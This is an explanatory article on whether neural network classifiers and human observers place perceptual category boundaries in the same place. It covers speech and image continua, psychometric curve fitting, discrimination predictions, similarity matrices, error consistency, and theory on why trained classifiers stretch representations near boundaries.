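# Do AI models and people draw perceptual category boundaries in the same place?

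## What is a category boundary, and what would it mean for a model to share ours?

A category boundary is the point on a continuum of stimuli where an observer switches from one label to another. Wavelength changes smoothly across a rainbow, yet people see separate bands of green and yellow. Listeners likewise hear either a "b" or a "p", even though speech sounds vary continuously. Artificial neural networks, the computer models that sort images and recordings into classes, also have category boundaries. Psychologists have measured human boundaries since the 1950s and compared them with those of networks since the 1970s. The comparison can help show how closely a model's sight or hearing resembles ours, and which inputs models and people will label differently.

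The syllables "ba" and "pa" are a convenient first example because they differ mainly in voice onset time, the interval between the burst of air when the lips open and the first vibration of the vocal cords. A typical English "b" has a voice onset time near 0 milliseconds and a typical "p" one of 40 or more, with the boundary at about 20, according to *Don't force it! Gradient speech categorization calls for continuous categorization tasks* (Apfelbaum, Kutlu and colleagues, 2022). A synthesizer can produce a series of syllables between the two in equal steps. Although each step changes the sound by the same amount, an English speaker who names the syllables one at a time answers "ba" almost every time below the boundary and "pa" almost every time above it, and wavers only in a narrow range around it.

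In an identification task, listeners name one stimulus at a time, while in a discrimination task they judge whether or how two stimuli differ. Abramson and Lisker used both in *Discriminability along the voicing continuum* (1967). They synthesized 31 syllables, varying the start of voicing in 10-millisecond steps from 150 milliseconds before the burst to 150 after it. For discrimination, they played three syllables, two of them identical, and asked which was the odd one out, with chance at one in three. English speakers did best when the odd syllable lay across the "ba"–"pa" boundary from the other two. Thai has three categories where English has two, and Thai speakers' discrimination peaked close to both of their boundaries, at about −20 and +40 milliseconds. The six Spanish speakers showed extra peaks away from their boundary, which Abramson and Lisker blamed on their own failure to explain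 the task.

### Categorical perception, strong and weak

Alvin Liberman and colleagues at Haskins Laboratories in New York reported the pattern in 1957, using synthetic syllables that ran from "ba" to "da". American listeners could tell a "ba" from a "da" better than they could tell two "ba"s apart, even when the physical difference was the same (Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal, 2021, *Categorical Perception*). The Haskins group explained this with the motor theory, which holds that people perceive speech through learned associations between sounds and the feel of producing them, according to *Legacy*, the laboratory's own history. The lips make a "b" and the tongue makes a "d", with no gesture halfway between, so listeners would hear a break where the sound has none.

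Much of the later evidence went against that explanation. Harnad (1987), in *Psychophysical and cognitive aspects of categorical perception*, reviewed findings that animals and infants who cannot yet talk have many of the same boundaries, and that some sounds other than speech produce the same pattern. Harnad therefore defined categorical perception without reference to speech, using two conditions. The observer must give stimuli along a physical continuum one label on one side of a boundary and a different label on the other, and must be able to discriminate smaller physical differences across that boundary than within either category.

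The early theory implied a stronger effect. If listeners perceived only the category, they could not tell two "ba"s apart, and their discrimination within a category would be at chance. No experiment has fully met that criterion. Scores within a category were low in the early work, but Apfelbaum and colleagues note that few studies found them truly at chance. Experimenters repeatedly found a boundary effect, in which listeners discriminated better across the boundary than within a category, but imperfectly in both cases. Harnad compares it to a digital watch that shows AM or PM and has an internal pacemaker that can put two events in order if they are far enough apart. When one event falls just before noon and the other just after, the change of label gives a second clue, so the watch makes fewer errors than with an equal gap in mid-morning. Some researchers now use separate names for the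 finding and the theory. *Internal structure of intonational categories*, a study of speech melody, uses "phoneme boundary effect" for the finding alone, because "categorical perception" has come to suggest that people hear through labels.

### Is human perception categorical at all?

Even the boundary effect may come more from the experimental task than from how people hear. In *The myth of categorical perception*, McMurray (2022) argues that categorical perception is an artefact of task demands, and that speech researchers widely know this. On this account, the ear and brain encode sound largely continuously, and listeners keep the fine detail because it helps them stay flexible.

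In the discrimination task that Liberman's group used, the listener hears sound A, then sound B, then a third sound X, and has to decide whether X matches A or B. This means comparing X with memories of A and B. The memory of a sound probably fades faster than the memory of its name, so listeners fall back on names, and two different "ba"s have the same name. Apfelbaum and colleagues describe a 2003 test of this idea, in which Schouten and colleagues used the same stimuli in several discrimination tasks. People discriminated better within categories when the task relied less on memory. In the task that relied least on memory, they performed well, and their performance had no relation to the boundary. Roberson and colleagues found a similar result for colour in 2009. When they presented colours simultaneously, so that nobody had to remember anything, the peak in discrimination at the boundary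 disappeared.

Other methods avoid the discrimination task. *Moving away from deficiency models*, a paper on bilingual listeners, describes an eye-tracking experiment in which people heard words on a continuum from "beach" to "peach" and clicked on the matching picture. They glanced at the peach more often when the voice onset time was 10 milliseconds than when it was 0, even on trials where they then clicked on the beach. They heard both sounds as "b", but the 10-millisecond sound was a slightly worse example of one. Priming experiments support the same conclusion. Hearing "king" speeds up the recognition of "queen", but less so when the "k" is closer to a "g".

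This is strong evidence against the idea that people discard everything but the label. It is less decisive against the milder claim that categories influence perception under some conditions, which is roughly what defenders still hold. *Neural Decoding Reveals Concurrent Phonemic and Subphonemic Representations of Speech Across Tasks* describes a long-standing compromise in which continuous and categorical modes of listening coexist, and adds that the classic pattern is more reliable for consonants than for vowels. *Hearing in categories and speech perception at the “cocktail party”* proposes that the categorical mode is useful in a noisy room, because a listener who retains an abstract code can do without the surface detail. Categories learned in the laboratory also complicate the sceptics' case. De Leeuw et al. (2016) found that the perceptual effects of such learning held up across substantially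 different ways of measuring performance, which is hard to explain if the effects come from one awkward task. However, Hanley and Roberson (2011), in *Categorical perception effects reflect differences in typicality on within-category trials*, attribute the boundary effect to how typical the stimuli are of their category, which would leave little for warped perception to explain.

People also differ from one another. *Consistency in phonetic categorization predicts successful speech-in-noise perception* distinguishes "gradient" listeners, whose answers shift gradually along a continuum, from "discrete" ones, and treats the consistency of a person's answers as a further difference. *Longitudinal Changes in the Structure of Speech Categorization Across School Age Years* reports that children become more gradient and more consistent as they get older, so categories do not simply sharpen with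 age. There is therefore no settled human pattern for a model to copy in every respect. The best-established part is the location of the boundary. Apfelbaum and colleagues distrust almost all other conclusions that researchers draw from a forced choice between two labels, but they accept the method for detecting where a boundary lies and when it moves.

### How a classifier comes to have a boundary

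Take a network that labels photographs as cats or dogs. It receives the image as a grid of numbers and passes them through a series of layers, each of which recombines the output of the one before. Near the end, the image has become an embedding, a list of perhaps several hundred numbers by which the network represents it internally. The last layer multiplies each of these numbers by a weight and adds up the results, once for "cat" and once for "dog". That gives two scores, and a standard formula turns them into probabilities:

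P(cat) = 1 / (1 + e^−(cat score − dog score))

If the scores are equal, the probability of "cat" is 0.5. If "cat" leads by 2, the probability is 0.88, and if it leads by 4, the probability is 0.98.

As a cat morphs into a dog in many small, even steps, the embedding and the scores shift a little at each step. The "cat" score is higher at one end and the "dog" score is higher at the other, so the two must be equal somewhere in between, and the label flips there. In the space of all possible embeddings, the points where the two scores are equal form a flat surface. The boundary on any particular continuum is where the continuum crosses that surface.

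On this account, a network can have a boundary without discarding any information. Even if its embedding moved the same distance at every step, it would still have a boundary because it must output one of two labels. Apfelbaum and colleagues point out that the same is true of human listeners. Someone who hears a sound as 60 per cent "b" and always picks the likelier answer will say "b" every time, so the labels will switch abruptly even though the underlying perception is graded. A classifier that outputs only its top label follows the same rule.

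Training may also make a network more sensitive to differences near a category boundary. Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal consider a network in which one layer encodes the stimulus with some noise and a second layer decides on the category. A small encoding error deep inside a category does not change the decision, but the same error close to the boundary can. A system that learns to make as few mistakes as possible should therefore encode stimuli most precisely near the boundary, so that equal physical steps produce larger changes in the embedding there than elsewhere. This would be a network's counterpart of categorical perception, which is distinct from merely having a boundary.

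### Four ways to match, and to fail to

"The model shares our boundary" can therefore mean several things. The model may switch labels at the same point as people. It may switch as sharply as they do. Its internal distances may stretch around the boundary to whatever extent perceived differences do in people. And it may rely on the same cues, the features of the stimulus that decide the label. A model can match people in one of these ways but not the others, as a made-up example with the "ba"–"pa" continuum shows. The figures are the percentage of "pa" answers from a listener and the percentage probability of "pa" from two models.

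| Voice onset time | 0 ms | 10 ms | 20 ms | 30 ms | 40 ms | 60 ms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listener | 0 | 2 | 50 | 98 | 100 | 100 |
| Model A | 2 | 12 | 50 | 88 | 98 | 100 |
| Model B | 0 | 0 | 2 | 50 | 98 | 100 |

Model A's boundary is in the same place as the listener's, but its probabilities change too gradually. Model B's boundary is as sharp as the listener's but comes 10 milliseconds too late. On clear cases, at 0 and 60 milliseconds, both models give the listener's label every time. Accuracy on these cases can't distinguish the models, because any boundary between the two clusters separates the clusters equally well.

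How closely a model should match human boundaries depends on which people it is compared with and how much they differ from one another. Abramson and Lisker's two individual Thai listeners had their lower boundaries at −10 and −35 milliseconds and their upper ones at +45 and +30. A model that missed the group average by 10 milliseconds would be no further from it than some native speakers are. English speakers would be the wrong comparison for such a model, because they have only one boundary on the same continuum.

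Stretching is harder to see, because labels reveal so little of it. The two scores depend only on how far the embedding moves in the one direction that separates them, so movement in any other direction doesn't affect the labels. In *Categorical Perception and the Evolution of Supervised Learning in Neural Nets*, Harnad, Hanson and Lubin (1991) therefore measured the distance between the internal patterns that two stimuli produce in a network. They counted it as categorical perception when training on labels shrank distances within categories or enlarged those between them. Two networks could give identical answers at every step in the table and differ completely on this measure. The human side of the comparison is also most disputed on this point.

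Correlated cues can hide a mismatch even better. In synthetic "ba"–"pa" series, a longer voice onset time usually comes with a higher starting frequency of the first formant, the lowest resonance of the vocal tract. A third model might ignore voice onset time, use only that frequency, and still reproduce the listener's row of the table exactly. The difference would show only in syllables synthesized so that the two cues pointed to different consonants. People also vary how much they rely on each cue. Kim, Clayards and Kong (2020) found that listeners identified vowels mostly by their spectral quality, the balance of frequencies in the sound, but relied more on duration when spectral quality no longer distinguished the vowels. Outline and surface texture are comparable cues in images, because they nearly always agree in ordinary photographs.

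The listener's boundary is at 20 milliseconds and Model B's is at 30, so the two label the sounds in between differently. At 25 milliseconds, on the curves behind the table, the listener answers "pa" 88 per cent of the time, while Model B gives "pa" a probability of 12 per cent. How often this causes trouble depends on how many real inputs fall in that range, and a test made up of clear examples includes none of them. A mismatch of cues can affect a much wider range of inputs, since it can lead a model to a different label whenever the cues point to different categories, even on inputs that people find easy.

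## How can the same boundary be measured in people and in networks?

To locate a person's boundary, a researcher runs an identification task along a continuum and fits a curve to the answers. Take a series of images that changes from a duck at position 0 to a rabbit at position 1. A person sees each image many times and must call it a duck or a rabbit. The share of "rabbit" answers climbs from near 0 to near 1 along the series, and the curve that describes this climb is the psychometric function. Researchers often use the logistic curve:

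P(rabbit) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(x − PSE)))

Here x is the position of the image, and β sets how steeply the curve rises. The PSE, or point of subjective equality, is the position where "duck" and "rabbit" are equally likely, and it marks the boundary. The slope of the curve at that point, β/4, is the observer's sensitivity, or how sharp the boundary is.

Suppose that a person has a PSE of 0.48 and a steepness of 25, while a classifier has a PSE of 0.42 and a steepness of 32. Their slopes at the boundary are 6.25 and 8, so a step of 0.01 there raises the probability of "rabbit" by about 6 percentage points for the person and 8 for the classifier. For the image at 0.45, the person's exponent is −25 × (0.45 − 0.48) = 0.75, which gives a probability of 1 / (1 + e^0.75), or 32 per cent. The classifier's exponent is −0.96, which gives 72 per cent. The two favour different labels only between 0.42 and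 0.48.

The fit needs a continuum that reaches well into both categories. Chen, Zhu and Wayland (2017), in *Effects of stimulus duration and vowel quality in cross-linguistic categorical perception*, asked Mandarin and English speakers whether the pitch of a vowel was level or moving. They fitted the logistic curve in its equivalent form, log(P / (1 − P)) = b0 + b1x, where the boundary is −b0/b1. For very short vowels, the fitted boundary often lay at or beyond the edge of the continuum, mainly below 80 milliseconds for Mandarin speakers and below 160 for English speakers.

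People also sometimes press the wrong key, even for an obvious duck. *Probing Human–Machine Perceptual Alignment with Semantically Ambiguous Images* (Hu, DuTell and colleagues, 2026) accounts for these errors with an extra parameter, λ, so that the curve runs from λ to 1 − λ instead of from 0 to 1. The slope becomes (1 − 2λ)β/4. If λ is 0.02, the invented person's slope drops from 6.25 to 6, and the PSE does not change.

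Fitting one curve to a whole group can make the boundary look more gradual than it is for anyone in the group. Suppose two people's curves both have a steepness of 25, but their PSEs are 0.40 and 0.56. Each curve has a slope of 6.25 at its midpoint, while the average of the two curves has a slope of only 2.6 at its midpoint. Hu and colleagues avoided this by fitting each participant separately and averaging the estimates.

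### Getting a comparable curve from a classifier

Researchers have to make several choices before they can fit the same formula to a classifier. Hu and colleagues tested eight classifiers trained on ImageNet, a collection of labeled photographs. Their human participants chose between two words, but the classifiers assigned probabilities to 1,000 labels, none of which was just "duck" or "rabbit". So the researchers picked two labels for ducks (drake and red-breasted merganser) and three for rabbits (wood rabbit, hare and Angora). They averaged the probabilities for each animal and rescaled the two averages to add up to 1.

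This merging rule can move the boundary. Suppose a classifier gives the duck labels probabilities of 0.10 and 0.02, and the rabbit labels 0.06, 0.05 and 0.01. Adding them gives 0.12 for each animal, which would put the image exactly on the boundary. Averaging them gives 0.06 for duck and 0.04 for rabbit, which would make the image a duck with a probability of 60 per cent. For the invented classifier above, switching from adding to averaging would shift the PSE by about 0.013, a fifth of the gap between the classifier's PSE and the person's.

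The other 995 labels account for 76 per cent of the probability in this example, so the classifier's top answer may be neither animal, which is no longer visible after rescaling. A person who thinks the image looks like a hamster also has to press one of the two keys, but that person knew the options.

Merging more labels raises the same problem. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, let people choose from 16 categories, such as "dog" and "chair", and averaged the networks' 1,000 probabilities into the same 16. Averaging stops a category from winning merely because it has many labels, but it also dilutes a confident answer. If "dog" covered 100 breeds and "bear" covered four species, a network that gave 0.9 to one breed of dog and 0.1 to one species of bear would average 0.009 for "dog" and 0.025 for "bear", so its answer would count as "bear".

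Slopes are harder to compare than locations. A person may call the same image a duck now and a rabbit later, and the psychometric function describes that variation. An ordinary classifier gives the same probabilities every time it sees the same image. Hu and colleagues created variation by drawing one random answer per image, with the classifier's probability of "rabbit" as the chance of drawing that answer. They repeated this to simulate 19 participants for each classifier, matching the 19 people whose duck–rabbit data they kept.

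The slope depends on how the network converts scores into probabilities. In a classifier with two labels, dividing both scores by 1.28 before the conversion would lower the steepness from 32 to 25, the same as the invented person's. The more likely label for each image would not change, and the PSE would stay at 0.42. Comparing boundary locations is therefore safer than comparing slopes. To show that a model is "more sensitive" than people, a researcher would need reason to think its probabilities correspond to human response rates.

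Viewing conditions differ too. Hu and colleagues showed each image for 500 milliseconds on the participants' own computers and phones, and Geirhos and colleagues showed theirs for 200 milliseconds. A classifier receives the whole image at full resolution, with no time limit. People also have noisy nervous systems and get tired over 300 trials. Hu and colleagues name both factors, along with decision strategy, as possible reasons for a human curve to be shallower than a model's. The slopes could therefore differ even if the person and the model treated the image in the same way.

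### Predicting discrimination from labels

Liberman's group used their discrimination task, known as ABX, to test whether labels alone could explain how well listeners told sounds apart. Suppose that a listener who has to match X to A or B remembers only the labels of the three sounds. When A and B get different labels, the listener picks the one whose label matches X's. When they get the same label, the listener has to guess. Adding up the probabilities of these cases gives the predicted share of correct answers:

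P(correct) = 0.5 + 0.5(pA − pB)²

pA and pB are the probabilities that the listener gives sounds A and B a particular label, such as "pa", in the identification task. The listener in the table above answered "pa" 2 per cent of the time at a voice onset time of 10 milliseconds and 98 per cent of the time at 30. This pair straddles the boundary, and the formula gives 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.96², or 96 per cent correct. The sounds at 40 and 60 milliseconds are just as far apart, but the listener called both "pa" every time, so the formula gives 50 per cent, the same as guessing. A more gradual boundary lowers the peak in predicted accuracy. With Model A's probabilities of 12 and 88 per cent for the first pair, the formula gives only 79 per cent.

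Listeners usually do better within a category than the formula predicts, but the formula is still a useful baseline because any performance above it must come from information that the labels leave out. Pollack and Pisoni (1971), in *On the comparison between identification and discrimination tests in speech perception*, showed that the same prediction holds for two other tasks. In one, listeners judge whether two sounds are the same. In the other, they hear two pairs and pick the pair whose members are more alike. If a listener scores differently on the three tasks, labelling can't be the reason, and the likely cause is that the tasks make different demands, such as ABX's heavy load on memory.

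ABX does not transfer directly to a network. X is an exact copy of A or B, so a network without internal noise would give it the same embedding as one of them and score 100 per cent on every pair that it encodes differently at all. Researchers have to add noise or, more simply, measure the distance between the embeddings of A and B.

### Comparing similarities between stimuli

The odd-one-out task is a common source of human similarity judgments to compare with distances between embeddings. A person sees three images and picks the one that belongs least. Someone who picks the car from a cat, a dog and a car has in effect judged the cat and the dog to be the most similar pair. *From photos to sketches* takes the trials that contain both of two objects and defines their similarity as the share in which people picked the third object. Subtracting this share from 1 gives the dissimilarity of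 the two objects, and a dissimilarity matrix is a table of this value for every pair.

The researcher then fills in a second matrix with the distances between the network's embeddings. The two matrices are in different units, so researchers usually compare their rank orders. Suppose people rate cat and dog as 0.2 apart, dog and duck as 0.6, and cat and duck as 0.7, while a network's distances for the same pairs are 3, 10 and 9. Cat and dog are the closest pair in both matrices, but the furthest pair differs. Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones, is 0.5 here.

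A model that represented only category labels would give every pair of items within a category the same dissimilarity, producing many tied ranks. For such cases, *Deep Supervised, but Not Unsupervised, Models May Explain IT Cortical Representation* recommends Kendall's tau-a rather than Spearman's rank correlation, because Spearman's is more likely to favour a simplified model with many ties over the true one.

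People do not fully agree with one another, so no model can be expected to match them perfectly. The noise ceiling estimates how closely a model could match them. *Distinct contributions of functional and deep neural network features to representational similarity*, a study of how people and their brains respond to scenes, estimates the ceiling's lower bound by correlating each participant's matrix with the average of everyone else's, and its upper bound by correlating each matrix with an average that includes that participant. In THINGS, a large set of odd-one-out judgements of object photographs, the ceiling is 67.8 per cent, which is how often one person's choice agreed with the majority of 29 others. Chance is 33.3 per cent, so a model that predicts 60 per cent of choices is more than three quarters of the way from chance to the ceiling.

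The THINGS photographs show 1,854 objects, which can form 1.06 billion triplets, so researchers collect judgements on a sample and fit an embedding to predict the rest. According to *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets for investigating object representations*, 1.46 million judgements were enough for the predictions to approach the ceiling. But such a broad collection is a poor test of any particular boundary, because a network could get a high correlation just by separating animals from vehicles. Testing a boundary requires a matrix that includes closely spaced steps along one continuum, so that the researcher can check whether neighbouring steps are more dissimilar when they fall on opposite sides of the boundary.

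### When a flexible fit favours the wrong model

A network may contain the information that people use but weight it differently. For example, its embedding might register size strongly when people mostly ignore size. Researchers often correct for this by multiplying the embedding by a matrix of weights fitted to human judgements. *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* learns a transformation of this kind from the THINGS judgements. The fitting improves predictions, but a full matrix for an embedding of 1,000 numbers has a million adjustable weights, so it becomes less clear whether the similarity to people comes from the network or from the fitting.

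Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, tested this using judgements generated by a known model. They first fitted 20 vision models to 4.5 million THINGS judgements and adjusted each model's randomness until its choices were as variable as people's. They then generated artificial judgements from one model at a time, refitted all 20 models to those judgements from scratch, and checked which one best predicted judgements on new images. If the method worked, the model that generated the data should have predicted best. They ran 600 of these simulations at each dataset size.

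With a few thousand training judgements, the model that had generated the data ranked first less than 20 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent by chance. With 100,000 judgements, which Avitan and Golan describe as typical of smaller experiments, it still ranked first less than half the time, and even with 4.2 million, less than 80 per cent of the time. The errors were also systematic, as a version of OpenAI's CLIP often ranked first on data that other models had generated. Reducing every embedding to 500 dimensions, which gave all models the same number of adjustable weights, did not help.

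This happened partly because fitting moved all the models towards the same human-like arrangement of the images, and the models it changed most were the hardest to identify afterwards. Using the original embeddings, or allowing fewer adjustments, made the models easier to tell apart but made their predictions worse. The exact percentages depend on which models are compared, and the simulations covered only one task. Identification was also easier than it would be in a real experiment, because the true model was always among the candidates. In a real experiment the true model is human perception, which is never one of the candidates. A good fitted score therefore shows that human judgements can be predicted from information in a network, but it is weak evidence that the network itself organises images as people do.

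### Comparing errors item by item

When every stimulus has a correct answer, researchers can ask whether a person and a model fail on the same ones. Two observers who are both 80 per cent accurate might make the same mistakes or entirely different ones. Geirhos and colleagues proposed error consistency to measure the difference. It is an application of Cohen's kappa, an older statistic for agreement between raters:

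kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Agreement here means that both observers are right or both are wrong. Suppose that two observers label 100 images with these results:

| | Second observer right | Second observer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| First observer right | 70 | 10 |
| First observer wrong | 10 | 10 |

Each observer is right on 80 of the 100 images. They are both right on 70 and both wrong on 10, so their observed agreement is 0.70 + 0.10 = 0.80. Two independent observers with these accuracies would both be right on 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 of the images and both wrong on 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so the expected agreement is 0.68. Kappa is therefore (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. In *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) interpret kappa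 as a rate of copying. When accuracies are equal, 0.375 is the score to expect if the second observer copied 37.5 per cent of the first one's results and was right or wrong independently on the rest.

Unequal accuracies limit how high the score can go. If a person is right on 95 per cent of images and a model on 60 per cent, they can agree on at most 65 per cent, and kappa cannot exceed 0.15 even if the model fails on every image the person gets wrong. A low score may therefore reflect only the gap in accuracy. A high score doesn't prove that the person and the model share a strategy, although a shared strategy would require shared errors. Geirhos and colleagues point out that two sorting algorithms can work quite differently and always return the same list.

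The measure is also noisy. Klein and colleagues estimated the uncertainty by bootstrapping: they repeatedly drew trials at random from the results, with repeats allowed, and recalculated kappa each time. In their simulations, the 95 per cent interval was about 0.2 wide with 400 trials, roughly the gap between people and machines in an influential earlier benchmark. They recommend at least 1,000 trials per observer and images hard enough to keep accuracy near 75 per cent. When they reanalysed that benchmark's 52 models, people were still more consistent with one another than with the models, but each model's interval overlapped with those of its neighbours in the ranking.

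A model's failure to agree with people also reveals little when images are so distorted that people can only guess, because people then no longer agree with one another. In *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (2026), Xu, Dickens and colleagues therefore grade distortions by how much they lower human accuracy and compare each model's score with the agreement between people.

Error consistency can't be used on the boundary itself, because an image halfway between a duck and a rabbit has no correct label. A researcher can instead apply Cohen's kappa to the labels that people and networks choose, or compare their points of subjective equality (PSEs).

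### How well the measures agree

If all these measures captured the same similarity to people, a model that scored well on one should score well on the others. Ahlert, Klein and colleagues (2024), in *How Aligned are Different Alignment Metrics?*, tested this with models from Brain-Score, a benchmark that ranks vision models by how closely they match primate brains and behaviour. Across 80 models and 69 measures, the average correlation between measures was only 0.198. Scores on the odd-one-out task correlated more strongly with similarity to V1, the first visual area of the cortex, than with other behavioural measures. But that comparison used only 42 models, and most of its correlations were not statistically significant.

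The choice of measure could change which model seemed most human-like. The two models with the highest overall scores on Brain-Score ranked only 71st and 75th on the brain measures alone. Ahlert and colleagues conclude that likeness to human perception has several dimensions, provided that the measures are sound. Noise probably explains some of the disagreement, since two unreliable scores will correlate weakly even when they measure the same thing. Klein and colleagues found that Brain-Score's error-consistency scores were too uncertain to determine which of the top ten models should rank second.

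## Do networks that learn categories come to show categorical perception?

Networks that learn to sort stimuli into categories usually develop categorical perception, meaning that the distances between their internal representations of the stimuli grow across the category boundary, shrink within the categories, or both. Harnad and colleagues found this pattern in 1991 in networks of fewer than 30 units, which learned to sort eight lines into two groups, such as "short" and "long".

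Each line was represented by a row of eight numbers. In the thermometer code, line 4 was 1 1 1 1 0 0 0 0, so lines of similar length had similar codes. In the place code, line 4 was 0 0 0 1 0 0 0 0, so any two lines had codes that differed by the same amount. Four other versions blurred these codes or sharpened their edges.

To get a baseline for the effect of category learning, the researchers first trained each network only to reproduce its input, which had to pass through a middle layer of "hidden" units, usually four. They measured the distance between two lines as the distance between the patterns of activity the lines produced in this layer. They then added one more output and trained the network to give lines 1 to 4 one name and lines 5 to 8 another, while still reproducing its input. When they measured the distances again, they found categorical perception with all six codes.

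They first suspected that the effect arose because the networks had to squeeze eight inputs into too few hidden units, but it persisted with 12 hidden units. A smaller version appeared as soon as a network could separate the two groups, so excessive training was not the cause. A stricter comparison used separate networks for the two tasks, so that no network carried over what it had learned from copying. In that comparison, the effect was much weaker and did not appear with every code.

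Harnad and colleagues attributed the warping to how these networks learn. Each hidden unit's activity must lie between 0 and 1. Learning to copy the lines pushed their activity patterns towards the edges and corners of this limited space, as far apart as possible. Learning the category names then pushed the patterns away from the surface dividing the two categories, and pushed hardest on those closest to it. The patterns had little room left to spread out, so those for lines on the same side ended up closer together.

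Later networks showed similar effects with other stimuli, including speech sounds (Damper and Harnad, 2000). But category learning does not always change distances much. Thériault, Pérez-Gay and colleagues (2018), in *Learning-induced categorical perception in a neural network model*, examined when it should. Their stimuli had between 10 and 100 features, each either −1 or 1. Some features always had opposite values in the two categories, and the rest were random. A network first learned to reconstruct the stimuli without labels, then to classify them with at least 99 per cent accuracy.

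Labels generally changed the distances more when fewer features distinguished the categories. When many features differ, as with cats and cars, the biggest differences in the data are already between the categories, so exposure alone separates them. Comparing distances before and after labelling can therefore miss categories that a network had already separated. When few features differ, the network has to give more weight to the relevant features and less to the others. *Category learning can alter perception and its neural correlates* (2018) proposes this kind of filtering as a possible mechanism in people too.

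### Why an efficient classifier stretches the boundary

These simulations don't show whether the stretching is specific to particular networks. In Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal's theory, any classifier with noisy units needs the stretching to make few mistakes. They derive mathematically where on a continuum the layer that encodes the stimulus should be most precise, and by how much.

Fisher information measures how much the layer's activity changes, relative to its noise, when the stimulus's position on the continuum, x, changes slightly. If the units have independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of σ, it is:

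F_code(x) = (sum of the squared slopes of the units' average responses at x) / σ²

This is a measure of local discriminability. Psychophysicists express how well an observer can tell two stimuli apart as d′, the separation between them in units of noise. For a small step δ along the continuum, an ideal reader of the layer's activity would achieve:

d′ = δ√F_code(x)

A unit whose average response rises by 0.5 over a step of 0.05 has a slope of 10. If σ is 1, this unit contributes 100 to the Fisher information and, on its own, gives the step a d′ of 0.5. Four such units give a Fisher information of 400 and a d′ of 1.

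A second quantity, the categorical Fisher information, measures how quickly the probabilities of the categories change along the continuum. It depends on the categories alone and not on the network. If one category has probability p, with a slope of p′, the other has probability 1 − p and the opposite slope, so:

F_cat(x) = p′²/p + p′²/(1 − p) = p′² / (p(1 − p))

If p follows a logistic curve with steepness β, its slope at any point is βp(1 − p). Substituting this gives:

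F_cat(x) = β²p(1 − p)

The product p(1 − p) is largest when p is 0.5, so the categorical information, F_cat, peaks at the boundary, where it equals β²/4. Suppose a continuum from duck to rabbit has a length of 1, and the true probability of "rabbit" has a steepness, β, of 25. F_cat is then 156 at the boundary, 56 where the probability of "rabbit" reaches 90 per cent, and only 6 where it reaches 99 per cent, which is 0.18 beyond the boundary.

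The two quantities come together in a formula for how much information about the category is lost to noise. For a layer with many units, the loss is approximately:

loss = ½ × average of F_cat(x) / F_code(x)

The average covers all the stimuli the network encounters. A layer has a limited number of noisy units, so it can't have high discriminability everywhere. The loss is smallest when discriminability is concentrated near the boundary, where F_cat is large.

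Suppose that half of the stimuli lie at the boundary and half at the 99 per cent point, where F_cat is about 25 times smaller, and that the average of F_code is fixed. The loss is smallest when F_code is proportional to the square root of F_cat, which makes it about five times higher at the boundary. This reduces the loss by 31 per cent compared with an even split. If the limit is instead on the total information that the layer carries about x, the best F_code is proportional to F_cat and is about 25 times higher at the boundary. Because d′ scales with the square root of F_code, it is about 2.2 times higher at the boundary in the first case and 5 times higher in the second. The theory therefore predicts a peak near the boundary, but its height depends on what limits the network.

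*Category learning in deep neural networks* (Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal, 2025) shows that standard training pushes classifiers towards minimising this loss, although it isn't their explicit training objective. Most classifiers learn by minimising cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as the network gives the correct label a lower probability. Minimising the average cross-entropy over all possible data also maximises the information that the hidden layers carry about the category. The paper extends the theory from a single known continuum to networks with many layers, which have to find the relevant dimensions in an input of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The proof assumes that the network learns from the full distribution of the data, and the formula for the loss requires a wide layer or very little noise. Real networks learn from a finite set of examples, so experiments must test whether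 they behave this way.

The same paper finds that the peak is not always exactly at the boundary. The logistic formula applies when two bell-shaped categories are equally spread out. If one is wider, the peak moves towards it. For categories centred at −1 and 1 with standard deviations of 0.6 and 0.9, the paper's equations put the boundary at −0.09 and the peak at about 0.01. With standard deviations of 1 and 2, the boundary is at 0.24 and the peak at 0.81, where the wider category has a probability of 72 per cent. Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal regard the shift as typically small, but a researcher who used the discrimination peak to locate the boundary between categories with very unequal spreads could misplace it considerably.

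### Stretching in trained image classifiers

Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal had already tested the prediction in 2021. They trained networks on the 60,000 training images of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and then examined how the networks responded to images between a 4 and a 9, two digits that networks often confuse. To make these images, they used an autoencoder, a network that compresses images and rebuilds them, and took even steps between the compressed versions of the 4 and the 9. The resulting 16 images all looked like plausible digits, whereas blending the pixels of the two originals would only have superimposed one digit on the other.

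Before training, neighbouring images were about equally far apart in the hidden layers all along the series. After training, the distance peaked clearly where the network's answer changed from 4 to 9. The researchers then repeated the test with a network of three hidden layers and 1,650 series between various pairs of digits, lining up the results at each boundary. All three layers showed the peak, and it became more pronounced with depth. The researchers had started with 4,500 pairs but dropped those whose series passed through a third digit or had a boundary too close to one end. The result therefore applies to clean transitions between two categories.

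In a harder test, a deeper network trained on 25,000 photographs of cats and dogs learned to classify them with about 95 per cent accuracy. Another network generated a series of morphs that went from a dog to a cat, then to a second cat, a second dog, and back to the first dog. In the last hidden layer, only neighbouring images on opposite sides of the cat–dog boundary were clearly distinct. The first layers showed no peak in distance between neighbouring images at that boundary. Distances in those layers mostly followed differences between pixels, and the largest came where a tongue appeared in the animal's mouth. This is evidence that the peak in the deeper layers comes from the categories, because a flaw in the spacing of the morphs should have affected the early layers too.

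The pattern also held for images that did not form a continuum. Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal compared the distances between images of the same category with those between images of different categories in each layer of VGG16, a 16-layer network trained on the thousand categories of ImageNet. The first layers separated the categories hardly better than those of an untrained copy, but the separation grew with depth.

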